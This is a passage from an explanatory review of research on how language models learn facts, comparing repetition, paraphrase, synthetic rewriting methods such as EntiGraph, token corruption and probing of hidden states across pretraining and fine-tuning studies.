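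Other studies confirm that rare facts are hard to learn, but they don't show whether a sharp limit exists, because any account in which more exposures help would predict their results. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) examines pretraining with low-precision, 4-bit numbers. On natural text, its models rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose between about 10 and 100 exposures. The 4-bit models needed more exposures than models trained at higher precision. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that in checkpoints of OLMo's 7-billion-weight model, the probability of recalling a fact rises roughly with the logarithm of how often it appears in the training data.

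Cutting the batch size to a sixteenth lowered the estimated threshold from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Most of that drop comes from each step covering fewer tokens. Measured in steps, the threshold fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000.

### One exposure at every step

Lee and colleagues studied longer and more difficult texts: twelve computer science papers, twelve opinions of US federal appeals courts and twelve medical case reports. They chose documents published after the training data for their OLMo-2 models was collected. They also searched that data for each document's title and ten of its sentences, and found no matches.

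The researchers built 6,435 factual probes and 430 inference probes from these documents. Each factual probe ends in a phrase taken from a sentence of the source, while the inference probes require combining statements. They also wrote multiple-choice versions of most of the probes. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion weights.

Lee and colleagues used a far more intense schedule than Chang and colleagues. All 36 documents, or rewritten versions of them, appeared at each of 100 consecutive steps. In the main runs, material about the documents made up nearly 40 percent of the training text. Lee and colleagues mostly measured what the model knew by the end of those steps, so if paraphrase slowed forgetting afterward, their results would not have shown it.

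In a smaller experiment with six documents, the 7-billion-weight model trained in batches of 64 sequences. On identical documents, its scores on the inference probes improved for about 20 exposures, then leveled off and fell sharply. With nine paraphrases in rotation alongside the original, the scores improved until about 40 exposures. Lee and colleagues explain the drop as overfitting, in which the model adapts so closely to particular texts that it gets worse at everything else. New wording delays this because the model can't lower its loss just by predicting one exact sequence better.

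The benefit of paraphrase depended on model size and batch size. At 1 billion weights, paraphrase was slightly harmful. For larger models, the benefit shrank as batches grew, and at 256 sequences, identical documents did nearly as well on the inference probes. On the factual probes, paraphrase helped models of 7 billion weights or more at small batch sizes, but at 256 sequences, it did slightly worse than identical documents for the 7- and 13-billion-weight models.

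The same documents went into every batch in this comparison, so increasing the batch size also increased the amount of ordinary text for each copy. If the six documents were of average length, they filled about an eighth of a batch of 64 sequences and about a thirtieth of a batch of 256. Lee and colleagues attribute the effect to this dilution. Someone who used large batches filled mostly with their own documents might therefore still need paraphrases.

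The run closest to real pretraining resumed the 7-billion-weight model at step 925,000 with its original optimizer state, data and learning-rate schedule, in batches of 1,024 sequences. All conditions had the same amount of text about the documents.

| Training text | Factual multiple choice | Inference multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Source documents repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
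| Source and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Source, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Repetition and paraphrase differed by about 14 of the 4,515 questions on the factual test, and their order reversed on the inference test, so paraphrase made no measurable difference here. Training only on auxiliary views did help, giving about 230 more correct answers to factual questions than repeating the source, and 28 more on the 322 inference questions. The run was still not quite ordinary pretraining. If it contained as much material about the documents as the main runs, that material made up about a tenth of the text, a far larger share than 36 documents would have on the web.

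The advantage of auxiliary views over paraphrases also grew with model size, from very little at 1 billion weights. The same advantage appeared in five models from other families or generations, where adding the views raised factual multiple-choice accuracy by 1.2 to 3.3 points. Lee and colleagues got similar results for two of the documents with human-written explanations from the web. *FictionalQA* (2025) offers some independent support. In that study, models were trained on several kinds of text about invented events, and bare lists of the facts improved their answers least, although such lists state the facts most directly.

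### Leaked answers and clever rewriters

Lee and colleagues counted exact target phrases to check for leaked answers, and the counts for the factual probes are reassuring. The phrases occurred 0.39 times per thousand tokens in the source documents, 0.22 times in the paraphrases and 0.11 times in the auxiliary views. Only a third of them appeared anywhere in the views.

The inference probes are less clear. Lee and colleagues write that the views contained the targets less often and covered fewer of them on every measure, but their figures don't fully support this. The views and the source each contained 51 percent of the inference targets, and the views contained more of the targets' two-word fragments, 77 percent versus 71 percent. Counting phrases would also miss the most likely kind of leak, which is that a textbook chapter may state a conclusion the paper only implies, so the model no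 longer has to infer it. That may be a legitimate reason to use textbook chapters, but it makes the gain on inference questions harder to interpret.

Practice with questions and answers doesn't seem to explain the gain on factual questions. When trained on only one kind of view, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 percent with questions and answers, 39.4 percent with textbook chapters and 38.8 percent with blog posts. The best score with paraphrases was 37.7 percent.

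A strong rewriting model might also add knowledge of its own. To test this, Lee and colleagues generated the views again with eleven setups, using rewriters from 12 billion to 744 billion weights where the size was known. The trained model's best factual scores ranged only from 38.5 to 40.5 percent and did not correlate with the rewriter's size or its accuracy on the questions. The highest score came from text written by gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI that had the least knowledge of the subjects. The scores did correlate with the amount of text a rewriter produced (0.68 across the eleven setups). When a rewriter produces less text, a training set of fixed size contains more repetition, so this correlation fits the idea that variety helps. But eleven setups are few, and all the rewriters were fairly capable.

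Related text can help even when it isn't about the document itself. Lee and colleagues replaced the extra copies and paraphrases with textbook chapters on the background that a document assumes, keeping the total amount of inserted text the same. The average gain in log-probability fell from 7.3 to 6.7 on factual probes and stayed at about 4.0 on inference probes, so the replaced copies had evidently been adding little.

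### Does batch size explain the disagreement?

Lee and colleagues propose that batch size explains why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrase. Allen-Zhu and Li trained with small batches and saw accuracy rise from 9.7 to 96.6 percent with paraphrasing. Chang and colleagues trained with large batches and, according to Lee and colleagues, found that paraphrase "degraded" factual learning.

Chang and colleagues also found that paraphrases produced smaller immediate gains than repetition, but that the two ended at a similar level. They used the slower forgetting of paraphrases to explain why deduplication improves models. "No clear difference in the end" would be a fairer summary of the comparison. That summary fits the proposal just as well, since Lee and colleagues also found no clear difference at a similar batch size. Their batches of 1,024 sequences held about 4.2 million tokens, exactly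 as many as the normal batches of Chang and colleagues.

The small-batch runs of Chang and colleagues are a more serious problem for the proposal. Their batches held about 262,000 tokens, the same number as in the run where Lee and colleagues saw identical text collapse. If small batches were enough to make paraphrase valuable, it should have had an advantage in these runs, but the decay constants show none. The likely reason is that Chang and colleagues showed each passage only ten times, with long gaps between, whereas the collapse began at about 20 exposures. A small batch seems to make paraphrase valuable only if the model also trains on the same text many times in quick succession.

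The results on biographies look like a different phenomenon. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model trained on one version of each biography recited the texts almost perfectly but couldn't answer most questions about them, rather than improving and then declining. Mixing questions into pretraining largely fixed this without any change in batch size. Lee and colleagues describe the gain from paraphrase as a gain in memorization, but paraphrase improved the extraction of facts.

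The three studies differ in many other ways.

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Chang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Partly pretrained model | Pretrained model |
| Other training text | None | Ordinary pretraining text | Ordinary pretraining text |
| Tokens per batch | 49,000 | 4.2 million, or 262,000 | 262,000 to 4.2 million in the runs described here |
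| Exposures | About 540 | 10, spaced 100 steps apart | At least one per step, for up to 100 steps |
| Form of paraphrase | New templates, shuffled sentences | Concise summary-like rewording | Rewording paragraph by paragraph |
| Main test | Exact answers to questions | Probability of a phrase | Probability of a phrase, multiple choice |

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, also differed, peaking at 0.001 in the biography experiments and at 0.00004 in most runs by Lee and colleagues. When Lee and colleagues varied it between 0.00002 and 0.00008, the advantages of paraphrases and auxiliary views both grew as the rate increased. The learning rate could therefore explain part of the contrast between the studies.

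The dilution that comes with larger batches did affect the results in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but it is untested as an explanation for the whole disagreement. Testing it would require training on the invented biographies at several batch sizes with everything else held fixed, or showing the Martian passages 40 or more times in small batches. The starting point seems at least as important, given how much the celebrities' biographies helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

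### Translation as an extreme paraphrase

A translation keeps a text's content but changes the words, so it might work like a very thorough paraphrase. Gaber and colleagues tested this in bilingual experiments. Their models trained on ordinary web text but, unlike those of Chang and colleagues or Lee and colleagues, started from random weights.

They used 2,048 facts, such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles." For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short texts per language in the style of news items, advertisements and forum replies. Groups of facts then appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in all sixteen combinations. To separate the two languages' contributions, Gaber and colleagues fitted

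$$\text{acc}_A = \alpha + \beta_A N_A + \beta_B N_B$$

where $\text{acc}_A$ is accuracy on multiple-choice questions in language A, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ count the exposures in each language. The ratio $\beta_B / \beta_A$ gives the value of an exposure in the other language, with 100 percent meaning that it helps as much as one in the language of the question. The reported score averages both directions.

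Taken literally, the 0.9 percent ratio for English and Arabic means that the 360-million-weight model needed more than a hundred exposures in Arabic to match one in English. The 7-billion-weight model, with a ratio of 5.9 percent, needed about 17. These numbers are rough because the formula assumes that accuracy rises in a straight line, but it rises steeply at first and then more slowly.

The model seems to need a shared vocabulary with shared meanings. When Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary but kept the Arabic word order, the ratio in the small model rose from 0.9 to 12.6 percent. When they shuffled the dictionary, so that the words were English but had the wrong meanings, the ratio was 3.0 percent. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave no transfer. In the experiment with two copies of English that used separate tokens, the ratio rose from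 8.6 to 82.7 percent when the copies shared 50 percent of each word's internal representation instead of 20 percent.

An ordinary paraphrase reuses the names and most of the vocabulary of the original, so the model can use what it has already learned about those tokens. Almost none of that learning applies to a translation into another script. Gaber and colleagues also transliterated the invented names, so even "Cultramive" shared no tokens across scripts.

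Translation could still help in other ways. The formula adds up the contributions of the two languages, so it measures whether Arabic texts can replace English ones. It has no term for Arabic texts making English ones more useful. Allen-Zhu and Li may have seen such an effect when French translations raised accuracy to about 40 percent, since their models could already recite the English biographies and lacked only a way to retrieve the facts. Gaber and colleagues had already worded every fact hundreds of ways in each language, which would have left little for such an effect to improve.

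## Teaching new documents and facts to finished models

An organization that wants a language model to know its manuals or case files usually has a finished model, a small set of documents and no way to resume the original training run. Most facts in such documents appear only once. The organization can train the model on the same documents repeatedly, or first use a language model to rewrite them into a larger training set (synthetic augmentation). Rewriting has a much larger advantage over repetition in experiments on finished models than in experiments during pretraining, although many of the experiments on finished models also use far more text in the rewritten condition.

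### Ten paraphrases of the news

For an early test in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) collected Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023. The events were too recent to be in the training data of their three 7-billion-weight models. GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages, and 910 remained after a manual check.

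Some models then trained further on the raw text of the original passages with the usual next-word objective, a method called continued pretraining. Others trained on a version of the data with ten GPT-4 paraphrases of each passage. For comparison, Ovadia and colleagues tried retrieval, in which a search program finds passages that resemble the question and adds them to the prompt.

| Model | Before training | Trained on original passages | Trained with ten paraphrases | Retrieval, no training |
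|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Training on the original passages left Llama 2 scoring below the 25 percent expected from guessing. With paraphrases, all three models scored higher than they had before training, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. Ovadia and colleagues proposed that to teach a model something new, "the knowledge must be repeated in numerous ways."

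The experiment can't separate the effect of repeating facts from the effect of varying their wording. No model made more than five passes over its data, so a model trained on the original passages had at most five exposures to each, while a model trained on ten paraphrases of each passage could have had fifty exposures to the same facts. Some of the gain may therefore come from the number of exposures alone.

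Later authors disagree about the result. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) write in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* that training on the paraphrases brought no consistent improvement, and Yang (2026) repeats this in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral thesis that incorporates the earlier paper. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, count the same study among those that made paraphrasing work. The results on the news questions fit *KItCAT*'s description better, with gains of 3.9 to 11.0 points over the untrained models. Results were inconsistent on the study's exam questions, which covered subjects such as anatomy and astronomy, but for those the models trained on Wikipedia text without paraphrases.

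Retrieval did far better, which is compatible with both readings. Training even made the models worse at using retrieved passages. Mistral's score with retrieval fell from 87.5 to 83.0 percent after training with paraphrases, and to 81.0 percent after training on the originals.

### Texts about pairs and triples

Like Lee and colleagues, Yang and colleagues start from the observation that the web covers well-known subjects in many forms, whereas a new branch of mathematics might exist only in a few textbooks. They propose to write the missing variety artificially and then continue pretraining on it, which they call synthetic continued pretraining. Their method for writing the texts, EntiGraph, has two steps:

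1. A language model reads a document and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts. For a linear algebra textbook, the list might include "linear space" and "vector".
2. The language model receives the document again with two or three entities from the list, and writes a text about how they are related in that document. It does this for every pair of entities and for some of the triples.

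The number of possible texts grows quickly with the length of the list. From $n$ entities one can form

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}$$

pairs and triples, so 30 entities give 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Each combination calls for a different text. A paraphrasing prompt makes the same request every time, and the results differ only because the model picks its words partly at random.

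The source documents, 265 articles and short books from the reading-comprehension test QuALITY, totaled 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo expanded them into 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many. Yang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on this text for two passes. About a tenth of the training data was ordinary web text, to limit forgetting.

The test had 4,609 four-option questions, which the model answered after reasoning in writing. Many of the original questions can't be understood without the article ("What does the author think about..."), so Yang and colleagues added the article's title and author to every question.

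Accuracy on these closed-book questions rose from 39.49 to 56.22 percent. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling brought a similar gain. Retrieval without training reached 60.35 percent, and retrieval with the EntiGraph-trained model reached 62.60. Combining the two methods therefore worked better than using either alone, unlike in the news experiment.

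Training the model repeatedly on the original articles made it worse than before, even though Yang and colleagues had tuned the number of passes (they settled on four) and the share of web text. They suggest that the articles' narrow style damaged the model's general English ability, and that the model learned little from seeing each fact worded only one way.

Yang and colleagues also paraphrased the articles many times, with separate prompts for easy, medium and hard rewordings. Additional paraphrases soon helped less. They stopped at 38 million tokens, when the paraphrases were clearly doing worse than EntiGraph.

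### Differences other than variety

The two extremes of this comparison involve very different amounts of training text: 910 million tokens (two passes over 455 million) and about 5 million (four passes over the originals). The comparison with paraphrases is fairer because both curves cover the range up to 38 million tokens. There are no paraphrase results beyond that point, so the gap between 56.22 percent and the best paraphrase score partly reflects a twelvefold difference in text.

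GPT-4 is a much stronger model than the one being trained, and it may have passed on some of its own knowledge. Yang and colleagues reply that GPT-4 scored only 51.30 percent without the articles, less than their trained model. GPT-4's prior knowledge of the articles therefore can't be the whole explanation. But GPT-4 was given each article while writing, and it answers 86.09 percent of the questions correctly when it has the articles. Its texts could therefore contain conclusions that an 8-billion-weight model would not have drawn from them. In the thesis, Yang describes the choice of a stronger model to write the texts as deliberate, since the aim was to study how efficiently a model learns from few documents, and says that this choice left open whether the gain was "genuine learning, or merely distillation from a stronger teacher".

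EntiGraph also changes more than wording. Its prompt tells the model to explain how the entities' interactions shape the document, much as many reading-comprehension questions do. The resulting texts are a new kind of text about the same material, so they resemble Lee and colleagues' auxiliary views more than they resemble paraphrases. Yang and colleagues' own explanation, developed in a mathematical model, is that these texts state relations the source only implies. If one sentence connects A with B and another connects B with C, an EntiGraph text can connect A with C directly.

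The small batch size also favored variety. Each batch held about 33,000 tokens, fewer than in any of the pretraining experiments, and Lee and colleagues found that repeated text does the most harm when batches are small.

In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of text, then asked them to summarize articles from memory. The model trained on EntiGraph data made fewer false claims than the one trained on paraphrases.

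### Seven fixed prompts

EntiGraph needs a new list of entities for every document. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, tried a simpler method. They wrote seven prompts and applied them repeatedly to every document. The prompts ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, critical-thinking questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and an explanation in the style of a teacher.

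They compared the method with EntiGraph, Active Reading and SEAL. Active Reading has a language model invent study strategies for each document and then apply them. SEAL trains the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a model trained on its texts answers questions more accurately. Within each benchmark, all methods used the same number of training tokens.

| Training text | SQuAD (120 million tokens) | QuALITY (455 million tokens) | MultiHop-RAG (15 million tokens) |
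|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.31% | 39.27% | 73.16% |
| Paraphrases | 86.86% | not tested | not tested |
| Questions and answers | 89.63% | 52.33% | not tested |
| SEAL | 74.23% | not tested | not tested |
| EntiGraph | not tested | 56.22% | 84.31% |
| Active Reading | 90.25% | 51.75% | 84.44% |
| Seven prompts | 91.27% | 57.03% | 88.36% |

On SQuAD, by contrast, plain paraphrasing achieved over 90 percent of the improvement that the seven prompts did, raising accuracy by 55.6 points compared with 60.0. The test covers 200 Wikipedia passages and 974 questions whose answers are phrases in the passages. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the paraphrases and then trained on them, so at least on this test, a model can gain a great deal from its own rewriting without a stronger teacher.

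After training with the seven prompts, the model scored almost as high as the 91.38 percent it reached with the passages in the prompt. This took about 4,000 times as much text as the passages contain.

Greater variety made learning more efficient. With 22 million tokens, the seven prompts reached 87.68 percent, more than paraphrases reached with 120 million.

A likely reason paraphrases did so well here and so poorly on QuALITY is that a SQuAD answer is stated in the passage, so any faithful paraphrase repeats it, while many QuALITY questions require the reader to interpret a long article. But the models, the writers and the length of the documents also differed. Tang and colleagues left paraphrases out of their QuALITY experiment because Yang and colleagues had found them weaker, so neither study shows how well several hundred million tokens of paraphrases would work on that test.

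Seven prompts beat EntiGraph on QuALITY by only 0.81 points, or about 37 questions, which is too small to mean much. The comparison is also uneven, since GPT-4 Turbo generated the EntiGraph texts and gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper open model from OpenAI, generated the others. In a separate test with 27 million tokens of questions and answers, replacing gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy from 47.47 to 52.99 percent. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between the size of the rewriting model and the results. One guess is that writing questions and answers about a long story requires a more capable model than writing a blog post about a research paper.

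Tang and colleagues also tested how many prompts they needed. Single prompts scored between 78.95 and 85.52 percent on SQuAD at 22 million tokens, below the 87.68 percent of the full set of seven. But two prompts together, one for implications and one for critical-thinking questions, scored 88.19 percent. On QuALITY, the same pair scored 51.51 percent, against 52.26 percent for the full set. Both differences between the pair and the full set are under one point. Going from one kind of text to two helped, but there is little sign that the other five added anything.

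### When training the rewriter reduces variety

SEAL had the highest accuracy on SQuAD when each passage had only a few rewritten versions. Its accuracy leveled off as Tang and colleagues generated more text, while the methods based on fixed prompts kept improving.

Many of SEAL's texts were nearly the same in content and format, which Tang and colleagues call diversity collapse. They measured it with a compression ratio, which is how many times smaller a text becomes when a program compresses it. Repetitive text has a higher ratio. Averaged over five documents, the ratio was 19.2 for SEAL, 5.1 for paraphrases and 4.4 for the seven prompts. Reinforcement learning taught the rewriter to produce the kind of text that had earned rewards, which works well for a few texts but poorly for thousands.

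This measure of variety doesn't always predict accuracy. The questions and answers were more repetitive than the paraphrases, with a ratio of 9.0, but led to higher accuracy (89.63 against 86.86 percent). They also gave the model practice in the test's format, which may have outweighed the repetition.

### Variation without meaning

A paraphrase gives the model the same fact in new words, but it also simply prevents the same string of tokens from coming back. Pulivarthi and colleagues, at IBM, built a method that does only the latter. At every pass through the data, their program replaces a random selection of the input tokens and leaves the tokens that the model must predict unchanged. Training minimizes

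$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P(s_t \mid \tilde{s}_1, \dots, \tilde{s}_{t-1}; \theta)$$

where $s_t$ is the original token at position $t$ and $\tilde{s}_1, \dots, \tilde{s}_{t-1}$ are the tokens before it, some of them corrupted.

In one example, the model reads "Michael ensures continues to lead product development like the irrigation Scientific Officer" but must still predict each next word of a normal sentence about Michael Chen, the Chief Scientific Officer. The corrupted sentence contains no new information and is hardly English. If paraphrases help only because they restate a fact meaningfully, training on such sentences should not work.

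Pulivarthi and colleagues tried four kinds of corruption on three models. They measured accuracy on closed-book questions about two technical manuals, a set of fictitious companies and little-known Wikipedia subjects. The table gives averages over the four collections.

| Training input | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| Unchanged text | 17.6% | 17.8% | 13.9% |
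| Random tokens inserted | 27.7% | 18.5% | 14.4% |
| Tokens replaced by a placeholder | 25.9% | 19.9% | 14.8% |
| Keywords replaced by a placeholder | 19.6% | 19.0% | 14.9% |
| Plausible substitutes inserted | 23.0% | 16.9% | 11.3% |

The benefit of random tokens depends heavily on the model. They improved Mistral's average by ten points, but Qwen's by at most 2.1 and Llama's by at most 1.0.

The plausible substitutes in the last row, such as "support" for "lead", come closest to a paraphrase. They did worse than random tokens in all three models, and worse than unchanged text in two of them. This may be because a model can learn to ignore an obviously misplaced word, but when the program swaps one person's name for another plausible one, the model learns to predict the right facts after the wrong name.

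Surface variation alone can therefore do part of what paraphrases do. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's account of their biography experiments, in which a model learned to predict an employer from the exact combination of facts before it. Corrupting the text breaks up such combinations. It may also protect against overfitting more generally. On the fictitious companies, Mistral's error on validation questions began to rise after about seven passes over unchanged text but stayed stable with corrupted text.

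The same collection shows what happens when corruption and rewriting are combined. These are Mistral's scores:

| Training text | Unchanged | With placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 13.6% | 27.6% |
| Tenfold paraphrases | 27.4% | 43.4% |
| Tenfold EntiGraph texts | 36.1% | 53.1% |

Corrupting the original documents matched tenfold paraphrasing with about 15 percent of the estimated compute. Paraphrases added 15.8 points when combined with corruption, slightly more than the 13.8 they added without it. Corruption already prevented exact repetition, so paraphrases should have added little if that were their only benefit. Paraphrasing seems to contribute something that random corruption can't, perhaps a different order of facts or statements that make a connection explicit.

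This argument is weakened by the study's own compute estimates, which imply that the model trained on each paraphrase about eleven times, so there was still plenty of exact repetition for corruption to disrupt. A stricter test would combine corruption with paraphrases that never recur. The EntiGraph texts also contained about twice as many tokens as the paraphrases, so EntiGraph's higher scores don't prove that its content was better.

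### One fact at a time

In all of these experiments, the model trained on a whole collection at once. O'Neill and colleagues instead taught Qwen3 models invented facts one by one, merging each change into the weights before starting the next. They compared repeating a statement in two fixed formats with training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences and contrasts with common beliefs.

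One of the facts was "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C." The test includes a direct question about this fact and a question about whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Lenient grading gives a model credit for just stating when Zorvathine melts, while strict grading requires it to conclude that the vessel would melt. The difference between the two scores measures how often a model states a fact without using it.

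Immediately after learning a fact from repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 points lower under strict grading than under lenient grading. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. This pattern held for models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. For the smaller model, it held both when training changed all the weights and when it only added small matrices to them, a technique called LoRA that needs less computation.

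Longer repetition didn't close the gap. When O'Neill and colleagues extended it from 24 to 192 training steps, accuracy on questions that require using the fact didn't consistently improve. To check whether the varied examples had given away the conclusions, they also trained a model for 192 steps on 24 different prompts that only asked for the fact or a restatement of it. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

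Varying the prompts for a fact during training is therefore enough, even without worked applications. However, the control doesn't separate the effect of new wording from that of practice in answering new prompts, and the experiments by Jang and colleagues suggest that such practice matters a great deal. A model trained only to produce one sentence will probably produce it whatever the question is.

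### How later facts affect earlier ones

After teaching the models twenty facts, O'Neill and colleagues tested them on the first nineteen. Models taught with repeated statements answered 1 percent of the questions correctly under strict grading, and models taught with varied examples answered 46 percent.

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether varied examples store a fact more durably. They taught a model one fact and then ten more, choosing the method separately for the early fact and the later ones, and repeated this for 24 early facts. The table gives strict accuracy on the early fact at the end.

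| How the model learned the early fact | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The method used for the later facts changed accuracy by 37.6 points on average, while the method used for the early fact made no clear difference. So varied training has a large advantage after twenty facts mostly because it does less harm to what the model had learned before.

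The result in the upper right cell resembles one from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, in which varied biographies of celebrities made facts about other people accessible. Here, a fact taught by repetition alone became as usable as any other when the model later trained on varied examples about something else. In both cases, how the model trains on other facts seems to matter more than how the fact itself is worded.

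Varied prompts don't guarantee that a model retains earlier facts well. O'Neill and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains a model to imitate the output probabilities of a copy that has the fact in its prompt. With the same varied prompts, accuracy on earlier facts was 13 percent when the copy wrote the training answers, and 27 or 31 percent when the model being trained wrote them, depending on how the researchers measured the difference between the two models' probabilities. Forcing successive LoRA updates to use separate directions in the weights didn't clearly help, raising accuracy on questions that require using a fact from 44.4 to 46.7 percent.

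These numbers come from harsh conditions, with only one example per batch and most of the facts contradicting what the model had learned in pretraining. The larger weight changes under repetition may also explain part of the difference. Even with varied examples, the average score on a small set of mathematics, general-knowledge and formatting tasks fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent over twenty facts.

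### Facts that remain likely but unavailable

Models taught by repetition failed every question about the 54 facts described earlier, but typically kept 69 percent of the gain in log-probability. O'Neill and colleagues found only three such failures among models taught with varied examples.

About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. That looks more like a strong habit masking an older memory than the loss of that memory.

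Another possible explanation is that training damaged the model in general, and O'Neill and colleagues checked for this. When they put the twenty facts back into the prompt, the model correctly answered 77.4 percent of the questions that required using them. When the prompt contained invented facts the model had never trained on, its accuracy fell from 83.3 to 73.9 percent over the course of training. The model could still use information it was given, but somewhat less well than before. However, they report these checks for models taught with varied examples, while the 54 forgotten facts come from models taught by repetition, which may have been damaged more.

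## Why varied statements help: probes, weights and simple models

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the failures on unvaried biographies to a shortcut, in which a model predicts a person's employer from the preceding facts rather than from the name. They call this "flawed logic" and look for signs of it inside the trained networks.

### Cues that compete with the name

A model can easily find the shortcut. The data allow 67,200 birth dates and 200 birth cities, or 13.4 million combinations, for only 100,000 people. The chance that anyone else shares both with Anya is under 1 percent, so after two sentences a model can distinguish her biography from almost all the others without using her name. The wording also identifies her, because each sentence follows one of about 50 templates, so the first four sentences can take more than 5 million forms.

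Rewording stops the templates from identifying her, and shuffling makes the date and city unreliable, so only the name remains a dependable cue.

The problem isn't specific to sentence order. Allen-Zhu and Li also found it in a network with a different training objective, which was to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, as in Google's older model BERT. After fine-tuning, the network answered questions about birth dates and majors well but did poorly on the other facts, even when the biographies varied. They attribute this to cues inside the answers. The network can predict "Bellevue" from the "WA" beside it, whereas the month, day and year of a birth date don't predict one another, and many majors are a single word. Varying the sentences doesn't help if a reliable cue remains next to the hidden word.

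### When the employer becomes predictable

At every token, a transformer computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, and it uses the last layer's hidden state to predict the next token. A linear probe is a small classifier used to look for some other piece of information in the same numbers. It scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the numbers and picks the one with the highest score.

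For position probing, Allen-Zhu and Li fed whole biographies into a trained model and took the hidden state at six places, one directly before each fact. They trained probes on these states to predict the first token of every fact still to come. The model stayed frozen apart from a small adjustment to how it represents individual tokens, so they describe the probes as nearly linear.

The table shows how well the probes predicted two of the facts from the first position, before the text had stated any fact. The figures for the fixed text are approximate and come from the next positions.

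| Biographies of each person | Major | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| One fixed text | about 5% | about 2% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order | 42.0% | 5.5% |
| One wording, five sentence orders | 72.5% | 97.0% |
| Five wordings, each with its sentences shuffled | 100% | 99.9% |

With one fixed text, accuracy on the employer was still only 2.4 percent directly before the major, but 99.5 percent directly before the employer. The date and city had identified the person well before that point. The model seems to work out the employer only when it has to write it.

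With five wordings in a fixed order, accuracy on the major rose more gradually, from 42.0 percent at the start to 60.1 percent after the birth date, 76.1 percent after the birth city and 99.5 percent directly before the major. The name was enough for some people, but the model needed the facts in between for others.

The scores for shuffled biographies need a correction. In one biography out of six, the employer comes first, so the first probe is directly before it, which makes the employer easy to predict. These cases alone would give an accuracy of about 17 percent, which is most of the 21.4 percent that the probe scored when each person had a single shuffled text. Without them, the score would be about 6 percent, which fits the model's poor answers in that condition. The easy cases can't explain scores of 97.0 or 99.9 percent.

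In another test, Allen-Zhu and Li kept the sentences in three pairs. The birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city, but the wording and the order of the pairs varied. The probes predicted the second fact of a pair much better once the first had appeared in the text. Using five biographies per person weakened this dependence but didn't remove it. So the model still learned the fixed order within each pair as a shortcut, even though everything else varied.

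### What the name alone reveals

Position probing can't fully separate the name from the text around it, since a phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance" may itself carry information about the person. Query probing avoids this problem by giving the model only a full name between a start and an end marker. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a linear classifier on the final hidden state to predict the six facts.

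The classifier's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions across the different kinds of biographies. The same was true for the network that fills in hidden words. When the training data included the celebrities with varied biographies, the probes could recover more facts about the other people directly from their names, even though those people's biographies hadn't changed.

This supports the shortcut explanation, but probes have limits. If a linear probe succeeds, the hidden state contains the information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it to answer questions. If the probe fails, the information may still exist in a more complicated form, in an earlier layer or at another token. Information is also harder to find in the last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next word.

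The close match with question answering is partly to be expected, because both tests give the model a name, train a small addition on some of the people and ask for facts about them. They should agree if facts are easy to reach from names, whatever the reason. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried more flexible probes, with small trainable changes to the body of the network, on the models trained on fixed texts. These did not do significantly better, which makes it less likely that the facts were only slightly out of the simpler probes' reach.

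### How the link to the name forms

Zucchet and colleagues investigated what attention does by changing it and observing the effect. Attention is the mechanism that lets a transformer bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. An attention pattern describes how strongly each token draws on each earlier token.

Zucchet and colleagues trained networks with 44 million weights on biographies that never repeated. The networks first learned which values are common, then their performance plateaued before they began to learn about individuals. To see what was happening during the plateau, the researchers saved copies of a network at different points in its training. They then trained new networks from the start, making each use the attention patterns of one saved copy throughout. A new network had no plateau when its patterns came from a copy saved after the plateau. Patterns from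 copies saved during the plateau helped more the later they were saved.

Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network. The network then attended more to the words that reveal the type of fact, such as "was born in", than to the name. This is enough to guess a common city, but it doesn't help the network learn Anya's city.

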